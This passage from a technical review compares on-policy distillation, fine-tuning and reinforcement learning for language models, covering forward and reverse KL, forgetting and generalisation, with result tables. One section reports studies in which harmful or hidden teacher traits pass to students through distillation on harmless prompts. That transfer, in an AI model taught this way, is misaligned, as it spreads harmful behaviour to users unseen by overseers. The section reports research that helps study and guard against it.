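Switching from a dataset to the model's own responses usually changes the labels and weights along with the contexts. Distillation allows a cleaner comparison because a teacher can score any text, so researchers can keep the teacher, prompts and loss fixed and change only the source of the responses.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, built a method that lets the user choose separately what fraction of the training responses the student writes and which divergence compares student and teacher. They distilled a T5 model with three billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On summarisation and school arithmetic, on-policy training with forward KL improved the students about twice as much as the usual distillation methods, which train on a fixed set of responses.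 The best divergence depended on the task.

### Four combinations of context and divergence

Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations of teacher or student contexts with forward or reverse KL, summing the loss over the whole vocabulary in each context. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Every run used the same mathematics problems, the same learning rate and 1,000 updates on 32 responses each. Half the runs cut off training responses at 128 tokens and the other half at 4,096.

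The table averages the published scores over both teachers and four mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the mean over three or five attempts per problem, and coverage uses the same attempts.

| Training length | Contexts | KL | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Teacher | Forward | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| 128 tokens | Teacher | Reverse | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| 128 tokens | Student | Forward | 29.2 | 46.2 |
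| 128 tokens | Student | Reverse | 34.5 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 tokens | Teacher | Forward | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| 4,096 tokens | Teacher | Reverse | 33.4 | 46.5 |
| 4,096 tokens | Student | Forward | 35.8 | 50.9 |
| 4,096 tokens | Student | Reverse | 36.5 | 48.7 |

Across all matched pairs, student contexts raised accuracy by 1.80 points and reverse KL raised it by 2.45. Almost all of the gain from student contexts came from the long runs, where it was 3.55 points. In the short runs, student contexts raised accuracy by 1.7 points with reverse KL and lowered it by 1.6 points with forward KL, so the average effect was close to zero. One likely reason is that teacher and student start from the same prompt, so their contexts are identical at the first token and diverge only as the responses get longer.

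Reverse KL had the opposite pattern, with a gain of 3.68 points in the short runs and 1.21 in the long ones. In the long runs it also drove the entropy of the student's next-token predictions close to zero and reduced coverage by 1.4 points. Students trained this way on their own contexts rarely ended a response before the 8,192-token limit. Their responses averaged at least 8,166 tokens on every benchmark, including school arithmetic.

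Zhao and colleagues found two remedies. The first mixed the two divergences with most of the weight on forward KL, which kept most of the accuracy and stabilised the length. The second started with short responses and lengthened them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With the smaller teacher, this schedule raised mean accuracy from 36.4 to 40.0 per cent and cut the average response length from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens. The improvement is as large as the gain from student contexts.

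### The price of fresh contexts

A trainer can reuse teacher contexts, but student contexts become outdated as the student changes. For the 128-token runs with the smaller teacher, Zhao and colleagues estimated that an update in teacher contexts takes about 23 trillion arithmetic operations if the trainer has stored the teacher's probabilities. An update in student contexts takes about 84 trillion: 8 trillion to generate the responses, 53 trillion for the teacher to score them, and the same 23 trillion to train the student. The compute for one update in student contexts is therefore enough for about 3.6 updates in teacher contexts. With reverse KL, students trained in teacher contexts reached 38 to 40 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark with substantially less compute than those trained in student contexts.

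That ratio excludes the one-time computation needed to produce the stored data, and storing full distributions takes about 150,000 numbers per token. If the trainer stores only the teacher's text and rescores it at every update, teacher contexts require more computation, about 76 trillion operations, and the ratio falls to 1.1. Student contexts would still take longer in practice, because a model generates tokens one at a time. The comparison also covers only short responses, where student contexts helped least.

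Shorter rollouts are one way to reduce the compute needed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, observed that the training signal is often concentrated near the start of a response. They stopped each rollout early and distilled only the opening part. This matched full on-policy distillation with 2 to 47 times fewer operations.

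### Short answers and two learning rates

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested combinations of context source, divergence and learning rate. Their main student was a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown-3, a puzzle in which the model combines three numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For each task, they first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama teacher, then trained the student for 150 updates with three random seeds per setting.

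The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with student contexts and 73 per cent with teacher contexts. Average accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 per cent with forward KL, whatever the contexts and learning rate, but ranged from 35 to 72 per cent with reverse KL. On the medical questions at the lower learning rate, reverse KL scored 69.3 per cent with student contexts and 5.7 per cent with teacher contexts, while forward KL scored 67.0 and 68.2 per cent respectively.

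They measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, code and social reasoning. The average score changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. When they tried further learning rates on Countdown-3, the student forgot slightly less with teacher contexts in nearly every comparison, whereas advocates of on-policy training would predict the reverse. With forward KL, the lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the task.

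The number of parameters that training changed also depended on the learning rate. At the lower rate, 85 to 90 per cent of parameters moved by less than $10^{-6}$, compared with 52 to 60 per cent at the higher rate. Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning changed fewer parameters than fine-tuning did. Piskorz and colleagues looked up the learning rates used to train the public models in that analysis. The median was $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the fine-tuned models and a tenth of that for the reinforcement-learning models, so the learning rate may account for some of the difference.

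The importance of the learning rate is consistent with the optimiser cancelling most differences in gradient size, which leaves the learning rate to largely determine how far a parameter moves in one step. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of only $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and none of their four combinations caused measurable forgetting. After the 128-token runs, the average on four general benchmarks was between 55.2 and 55.5 per cent, compared with 55.2 before training.

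### The gradients behind the difference

The sensitivity of reverse KL follows from the updates to the logits. In a context $c$, the directions that reduce the two divergences change the logit of token $a$ by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward:}\quad & p(a \mid c) - \pi_\theta(a \mid c), \\
\text{reverse:}\quad & \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\left[\log\frac{p(a \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p)\right].
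\end{aligned}$$

The forward update is the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 and is zero only where the two agree. The reverse update is multiplied by the student's probability, so it is close to zero for a token to which the student assigns very low probability, however high the teacher's probability is.

Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C its usual probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but the student now gives them 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. Forward KL raises the logit of B by 0.80. Reverse KL raises it by only 0.009, and raises the logit of C by 0.20 even though the teacher and student already give C the same probability. Early in training, teacher-written text tends to contain many such contexts, because it includes choices that the student would rarely make. Training with reverse KL is therefore slow on that text.

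In the opposite case, where the student gives a token much more probability than the teacher does, reverse KL is unstable. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives the first a probability of one in a million, forward KL changes each logit by 0.5 and reverse KL changes it by 3.5. As the teacher's probability for that token approaches zero, the forward update stays at 0.5 while the reverse update grows without limit.

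Piskorz and colleagues proved a theorem about how this contrast affects updates when the context source changes. If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters are bounded, the expected forward-KL updates under two sources differ by at most a constant times the total variation distance between the sources. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two sources assign to the same set of responses. No such constant exists for reverse KL unless the log-ratios are also bounded. If the context in the last example appears in 1 per cent of the responses from one source and never in those from the other, the average update to a logit differs by 0.005 under forward KL and by 0.035 under reverse KL. The theorem covers a single update, so it doesn't guarantee that two complete training runs will reach the same result.

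To test the prediction, they trained students on text from a blend of the two models:

$$\log \pi_\lambda(a \mid c) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\log p(a \mid c) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the teacher and $\lambda = 1$ the student. At $\lambda = 0$, student probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and teacher probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 blend into 0.35, 0.52 and 0.13. The experiments also included values of $\lambda$ out to ±2, which exaggerates the tokens that one model prefers more than the other does. On Countdown-3, forward KL stayed above 80 per cent accuracy over the whole range and varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. Reverse KL did well when the blend favoured the student but deteriorated when it favoured the teacher. At the higher learning rate, reverse KL was unstable over the whole range and sometimes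 collapsed.

The main runs used gradient clipping, which limited the length of every gradient to 1. Without clipping, reverse KL performed much worse and forward KL remained effective, which is consistent with the formulas. Replacing the sum over the vocabulary with a single sampled token did not change the main patterns.

Runs with similar final scores can train very differently. With forward KL in student contexts, the student's text became largely incoherent within the first 20 updates. The teacher's predictions on this text were close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, with an entropy approaching 12 nats. The student's predictions were nearly as uniform, so the KL was small even though the text was useless. Training then repaired the responses from the beginning, because the teacher's predictions for later tokens improved once the earlier tokens made sense. After 50 updates, the student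 answered 37 per cent of the science questions correctly when Piskorz and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. At the training temperature of 1, its accuracy was much lower.

### Harder puzzles and later reinforcement learning

Student contexts had a clearer advantage when the test was harder than the training task. Piskorz and colleagues tested the students trained on Countdown-3 on a version with four numbers. At the lower learning rate, pass@1 and pass@10 were 10 to 15 per cent higher after training on student-favoured text than on teacher-favoured text, under both divergences. On the original task, forward and reverse KL gave similar single-attempt accuracy in student contexts, but forward KL gave much higher pass@10.

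The advantage on harder puzzles did not reliably persist through further training. When Piskorz and colleagues continued training with 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, students distilled in teacher contexts reached the highest final rewards, even though they had started with almost no correct answers. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. These rewards were measured on training problems, not held-out ones.

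Zhao and colleagues' results show a similar loss after 1,000 steps of GRPO. When GRPO followed the 4,096-token runs, the advantage of student contexts shrank from 3.55 points to 0.2. Average accuracy fell from 35.0 to 30.1 per cent after reverse KL training, but rose slightly from 33.7 to 34.0 per cent after forward KL training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to low entropy, since a student that always writes nearly the same response leaves few alternatives for reinforcement learning to compare.

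However, GRPO sometimes lowered accuracy after forward KL distillation. In student contexts, it raised average accuracy from 36.0 to 38.4 per cent after distillation from the smaller teacher, but lowered it from 35.5 to 30.8 per cent after distillation from the larger one, where every response ran to the length limit. Because GRPO lowered accuracy in many of these runs, the results may reflect this particular setup more than reinforcement learning after distillation in general.

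### Copying the teacher's style

A teacher's responses also have features unrelated to the task. To test which of these a student learns, Piskorz and colleagues prompted a three-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to reason only in Spanish and gave it a correct solution to each science question. The student, with 1.5 billion parameters, received only the question. The researchers then sampled 1,000 responses from each trained student and used GPT-5 to identify the language.

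Three of the four combinations switched almost completely to Spanish. Reverse KL largely kept the student's English, but only when the student wrote the contexts. The student starts out writing English, and after English text the teacher still gives English continuations some probability. Reverse KL can then match the teacher on those continuations while giving almost no weight to Spanish words that the student never samples. Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the difference in language was far larger than the differences in accuracy.

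This protection does not extend to every teacher trait. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on harmful responses to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice, then distilled them on harmless prompts into students that started from the same original model. Students became misaligned even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher supplied only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. They became more misaligned than students fine-tuned on the teacher's responses, and about as misaligned as students trained to match the teacher's full distribution on those responses. For a given teacher, the training text affected how misaligned the student became, while the teacher determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most.

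*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found a comparable effect for a harmless trait, a preference for a particular animal. About 5,000 student-written samples were enough for every student to give its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a control student did. The median increase was between 0.09 and 0.31, depending on the animal.

The formula for reverse KL suggests why these traits transfer to the student when Spanish doesn't. Switching to Spanish requires words that the student almost never samples, but a preference may consist of small changes to the probabilities of words it already uses, which reverse KL transmits easily.

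### Students of degraded teachers

Two smaller experiments use a teacher that training has damaged. Nie fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once gently and once with deliberately aggressive settings, and used each resulting model as a teacher. The student wrote the beginning of a response, the teacher added a short continuation, and the student trained on that continuation by maximum likelihood. Nie used TruthfulQA and MMLU to measure what the models retained.

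| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Student of the gentle teacher | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Student of the aggressive teacher | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |

The student of the aggressive teacher outperformed it on all three tests. Nie argues that a damaged teacher may still predict the next token well in contexts that the student reaches, while the teacher's own responses lead to worse contexts. But the base model also outperformed this teacher on all three tests, so a student could do so just by staying closer to the base model. The student scored 1.8 points higher than the base model on GSM8K and lower on the other two tests. Isolating the effect of the contexts would require a second student, trained with the same settings on the same teacher's own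 responses.

In a variant where the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 44.8 to 4 per cent. Nie concludes that one-step supervision may be too weak for reasoning. But a weak signal alone would have left accuracy near its starting level, so something in the training must have damaged the model. Both larger studies also used next-token supervision in student contexts, and most of their runs improved the student. The drop was therefore probably caused by a problem with this run or its settings. For example, training may have stopped during the incoherent phase that Piskorz and colleagues observed, before the student recovered.

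The second experiment, from nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, compares two teachers trained to repair a bug in a function without rewriting anything else. One teacher learned by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, and each then taught a student through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The test used types of bugs that did not appear in training. Edit distance measured how much of the function a model changed unnecessarily, and LiveCodeBench measured general programming ability.

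| Model | Bugs fixed | Edit distance | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned teacher | 77.5% | 0.450 | 28.6% |
| Its student | 80.0% | 0.059 | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement-learning teacher | 79.2% | 0.063 | 32.0% |
| Its student | 78.7% | 0.055 | 31.4% |

The fine-tuned teacher rewrote far too much code on unfamiliar bugs, but its student changed as little code as the other student. nrehiew expected the better teacher to produce the better student, and concludes that where the contexts come from matters more than the teacher. If this is right, a developer could overtrain a specialist by fine-tuning and then recover most of the lost general ability by distilling it on-policy.

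The edit distances support that conclusion better than the LiveCodeBench scores do. The teachers differed by 3.4 points on LiveCodeBench and their students by 1.7, so half of the difference remained. The experiment also has no student trained in teacher contexts, so the improvement over the fine-tuned teacher could come from the student's contexts, from reverse KL, or from training that moved the student less than fine-tuning moved the teacher.

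### Why the results differ

Zhao and colleagues found a benefit from student contexts, while Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent benefit on the training tasks. The two studies tested different conditions, however.

| Experiment | Teacher | Training responses | Learning rate | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | General models, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Up to 128 or 4,096 tokens | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Three for training curves |
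| Piskorz and colleagues, main runs | 8 billion parameters, trained on each task | 94 to 135 tokens on average | $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Three |
| Piskorz and colleagues, longer mathematics | Mathematics model, 1.5 billion parameters | 622 tokens on average | $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | One |

Response length may explain much of the disagreement. In the 128-token runs of Zhao and colleagues, the average effect of the contexts was close to zero. Piskorz and colleagues used responses of similar length in their main runs, and their best accuracies with student and teacher contexts were nearly equal. Their results with reverse KL alone, however, depended strongly on the contexts. With longer mathematics solutions, they also got their best result with student contexts, using reverse KL at the lower learning rate. That student reached 59.0 per cent on MATH-500, up from 53.1 before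 training. They call the advantage of student contexts suggestive because it comes from a single run, and they selected the best checkpoint using the test they report.

Longer student-written text improves only some parts of the supervision. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a four-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8 per cent of MATH500 on its own, but its accuracy fell steadily as it continued from longer stretches of a weaker student's work. The best training length may therefore lie between a hundred tokens and several thousand, which would also fit the success of Zhao and colleagues' gradual schedule.

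The studies also disagree about which divergence works better, since reverse KL was more accurate in one and forward KL was more reliable in the other. One plausible reason is the gap between teacher and student. At the start of the Llama runs, the student's tokens had an average probability of only about 20 per cent under the teacher. Piskorz and colleagues also computed the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, which squares them and rescales the results to sum to one. This turns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015, and nearly doubles the reverse-KL weight of a sampled A, from −1.95 to −3.83. Larger log-ratios make reverse KL less stable, and so does a higher learning rate; theirs was 20 to 100 times that of Zhao and colleagues. In the longer mathematics runs, where the teacher's temperature in the loss was 1, reverse KL performed best.

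Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues gave each student five attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so one correct answer is worth 0.67 points. With a fixed training length, none of the four combinations exceeded 2.67 per cent after distillation, which is four correct answers out of 150. The published scores also have no error bars. The 3.55-point advantage of student contexts in the long runs is more credible than any single comparison, because student contexts gave higher accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH500 for each teacher and each divergence. No one has yet tested whether the advantage persists at other learning rates, or at equal compute, for responses of that length.

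## Comparisons of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as whole methods

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less and generalises better than fine-tuning comes from comparisons of whole methods. These comparisons change the contexts, labels and weights together, so any of the three could cause a difference in results. Some studies do include control experiments that narrow down the cause.

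### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with seven billion parameters to pick up a can. Fine-tuning and GRPO used the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The fine-tuning data contained one correct solution per prompt, written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and by GPT-4o for chemistry. For the language models, they measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and code.

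A model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old benchmarks stayed almost constant with GRPO but fell with fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with higher scores on those benchmarks but showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned.

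These runs do not show which part of GRPO protects the old abilities. DeepSeek R1's solutions probably differ in style from anything a small instruction-tuned model would write, so the fine-tuned model may have had to learn a new writing style as well as a new task. A further experiment on the chemistry questions isolates the effect of the negative weights that GRPO gives to wrong answers. It added a version of REINFORCE that gives correct rollouts a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from stored pairs of correct and incorrect responses. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like fine-tuning. Negative weights therefore do not explain the difference. Fine-tuning and this version of REINFORCE both give correct responses a weight of 1, so the remaining difference is who wrote the responses, which determines both contexts and labels.

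### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the method. They trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all acceptable answers for an image of a 4. They had also pretrained the network on images of clothing, which they used to measure forgetting. One fine-tuning dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity.

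The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model, averaged over inputs from the new task. In the digit task, all methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the fit explained 71 per cent. The KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93 per cent in the digit task, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. The best predictor is also convenient because it requires no data from the old tasks.

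### Why sampling favours a nearby solution

To explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model, Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a task often has many equally good solutions. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the verifier accepts both B and C. Any distribution $q$ over B and C earns full reward, and its distance from the starting model is

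$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0^+) - \log p_0.$$

Here $\pi_0^+$ is the starting model's success-conditioned distribution and $p_0$ is its pass rate, 0.3. The last term does not depend on $q$, so the nearest solution is $\pi_0^+$, which puts two-thirds of the probability on B and one-third on C and is 1.20 nats from the starting model. A model that exactly imitates a demonstrator ends up 1.61 nats away if the demonstrator always writes B, and 2.30 nats away if the demonstrator always writes C. The demonstrator's answers determine which distribution fine-tuning reaches, while reinforcement learning can only reweight answers that the model already produces.

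They also prove that if the trainer alternates between computing the success-conditioned distribution and fitting the model to it, the model converges to the fully rewarded solution nearest to its starting point. The proof requires each fit to be exact or nearly exact, and the family of models to have a geometry that neural networks generally lack. The KL that this solution minimises also has its arguments in the opposite order from the KL that best predicted forgetting.

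Ordinary policy-gradient steps can miss the nearest solution even when there are only three answers, each with its own logit. Each step raises an accepted answer's logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, so B's logit rises twice as fast as C's at first, and B's lead keeps growing. After many small, noise-free steps, when 99 per cent of answers are correct, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.01, 0.925 and 0.065. This distribution is 1.35 nats from the starting one, compared with 1.14 for the nearest distribution with the same pass rate. If training continued indefinitely, almost all the probability would go to B.

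Fine-tuning on well-chosen labels should therefore be able to cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the digit task by calculating the nearest fully correct distribution for each image and drawing fine-tuning labels from it. The resulting models had a better trade-off than those trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on data written by a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. The data were fixed in both cases, so limiting forgetting does not require data written by the current model.

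### How fresh the data must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model trained on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown arithmetic puzzles. The fine-tuning data were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The first number in each cell is the gain on the trained task in percentage points, and the second is the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

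| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
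| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE with raw rewards also caused little forgetting, so low forgetting does not depend on GRPO's advantages. But in some combinations of model and task, REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO, which could itself explain the low forgetting. Qwen on Countdown is a fairer test because REINFORCE and fine-tuning gained about the same amount. In that test, only fine-tuning damaged the other abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

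Piskorz and colleagues attributed forgetting mainly to the learning rate. But Shenfeld and colleagues had tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over overlapping ranges of learning rates, and Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate made fine-tuned models forget less but also made them less accurate on the new task.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on their own correct responses, sampled before training. After training on MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on the other tasks and Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 under GRPO. The argument in *RL's Razor* suggests that the models should forget little, because these responses are draws from $\pi_0^+$, the nearest solution. But both models moved much further from their starting points than under GRPO, so training on data from a nearby distribution did not keep them nearby. A likely reason is that they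 trained on at most five responses per prompt, with two passes over the data, and so could fit the quirks of a small sample. Fine-tuning also gives every correct response a weight of 1 even if the model already solves the problem reliably, whereas GRPO's advantages are zero when all five responses are correct.

When the current model wrote a new set of responses at the start of each pass, fine-tuning on the correct ones matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Every training response still had a weight of 1, so the reduction in forgetting came from the data rather than the weights. The responses may have helped because they were more recent or because they were more varied, since each pass also supplied text that the model had not trained on before. Fine-tuning on responses saved from a GRPO run worked almost as well, with slightly more forgetting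 than GRPO itself.

The link between forgetting and distance was weaker here than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama-3.2-1B by 70.6 on the KL measure without any average loss, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after moving by only 3.0. The KL scale evidently differs between tasks. Even within one task, the model that moved further sometimes forgot less.

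Chen and colleagues examined why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can preserve old knowledge, even though it minimises a reverse KL, which favours a single peak and might be expected to erase that knowledge. They ran a simulation with bell curves, in which one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it forgot more with reverse KL, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had a separate second curve, training with reverse KL moved that curve to the new task and left the old peak largely intact, while training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap. The model also began to forget with reverse KL when the new task was further from the second curve. By this account, reinforcement learning protects old knowledge only if the model already does something close to the new task.

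### Generalisation to new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can apply a changed rule. In their card game, the model must combine four cards arithmetically to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city. All runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, and the two methods used equal computation.

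| Test condition | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

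Fine-tuning lowered the score in every test, and reinforcement learning raised it. But the methods differed in more than their update rule. Fine-tuning used single expert answers, while in reinforcement learning the model could try again after a message from the verifier, so its contexts included failed attempts and feedback. The card test also allowed several attempts, and one success was enough. With equal computation, reinforcement learning improved the card score under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one.

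Chu and colleagues tried to close this gap by fine-tuning on sequences that contained errors and verifier messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, so they concluded that fine-tuning itself, rather than its data, causes memorisation. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) also cites this result as evidence against an explanation based on data quality. But the added sequences changed only some features of the data, and other features mattered more in later experiments.

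Reinforcement learning failed when it started from the original Llama model, whose long, unstructured responses rarely earned a reward. It also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily overfitted checkpoint.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, first reproduced the failure of fine-tuning in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that a model that always sees the same rule in its prompt learns to ignore the rule. They tested this by stating a new rule but grading the answers by the old one. They also fine-tuned models on prompts with varied rules and on solutions that included the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of card problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

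| Training | Old rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards | New rule stated, old rule graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 68 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 | 0 |

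The last column supports their suspicion. The model trained on answers alone had learned the arithmetic but kept applying the old rule. Varied prompts fixed this when the new values were small. On the test that Chu and colleagues had used, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, success was only 6 per cent with varied prompts alone. That test requires both a new rule and arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and written reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. In Sokoban, where the test gives the moves new names, varied prompts mattered more. With one set of arbitrary symbols, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 22 per cent with reasoning alone to 100 per cent when varied prompts were added.

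All the fine-tuned models in the table were trained with the same loss, with a weight of 1, so that loss does not inevitably cause memorisation. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear. The reasoning in the fine-tuning data came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on each task, with wrong responses removed. Fine-tuning therefore copied behaviour that reinforcement learning had helped to produce, and the experiment does not show that fine-tuning could have found that behaviour on its own. Lin and colleagues also report only one reinforcement-learning condition per model and task, so their results do not measure how much varied prompts would have helped reinforcement learning. On Sokoban, their Llama model reached only 43 per cent on the training task after reinforcement learning, so its low scores on new versions are weak evidence about generalisation.

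The methods also differ in how much data they use. Reinforcement learning samples many responses to each prompt, while a fine-tuning set may contain only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) equalised the amount of data for Qwen models. Giving fine-tuning as many correct rollouts as reinforcement learning had used greatly improved its generalisation. Matching the total number of rollouts, correct or not, brought it level with reinforcement learning. Adding a careful mixture of data sources, which also worked much better than data from a single larger model, put fine-tuning ahead.

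Other work takes a similar view of the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the fine-tuning examples to try to narrow the generalisation gap in models that handle images. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons did not separate the effects of optimisation, data and the starting model's ability, since many used small or early models and some used responses of uneven quality. It also distinguishes learning something that generalises from keeping old abilities, so the evidence on forgetting does not settle whether reinforcement learning generalises better.

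### When online and offline training have the same optimum

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the verifier supplied information that was not in the demonstrations, though a simple pass or fail carries at most one bit per rollout. Results from training on human preferences are harder to explain. An offline method such as DPO trains the model directly on the recorded comparisons, while an online method first trains a reward model on the same comparisons, then uses it to score new samples from the model. Online methods usually perform better, even though neither the reward model nor the new samples add any information about human preferences beyond what the comparisons contain.

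Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the extra step makes no difference. They use the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Leaving out the reference model for simplicity, offline training sets $r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ that makes the recorded preferences most likely. Online training fits a reward $\hat r$ to the same preferences and then maximises expected reward plus entropy. If the possible reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible policies, the best reward model is $\log \hat\pi$, and the second stage maximises

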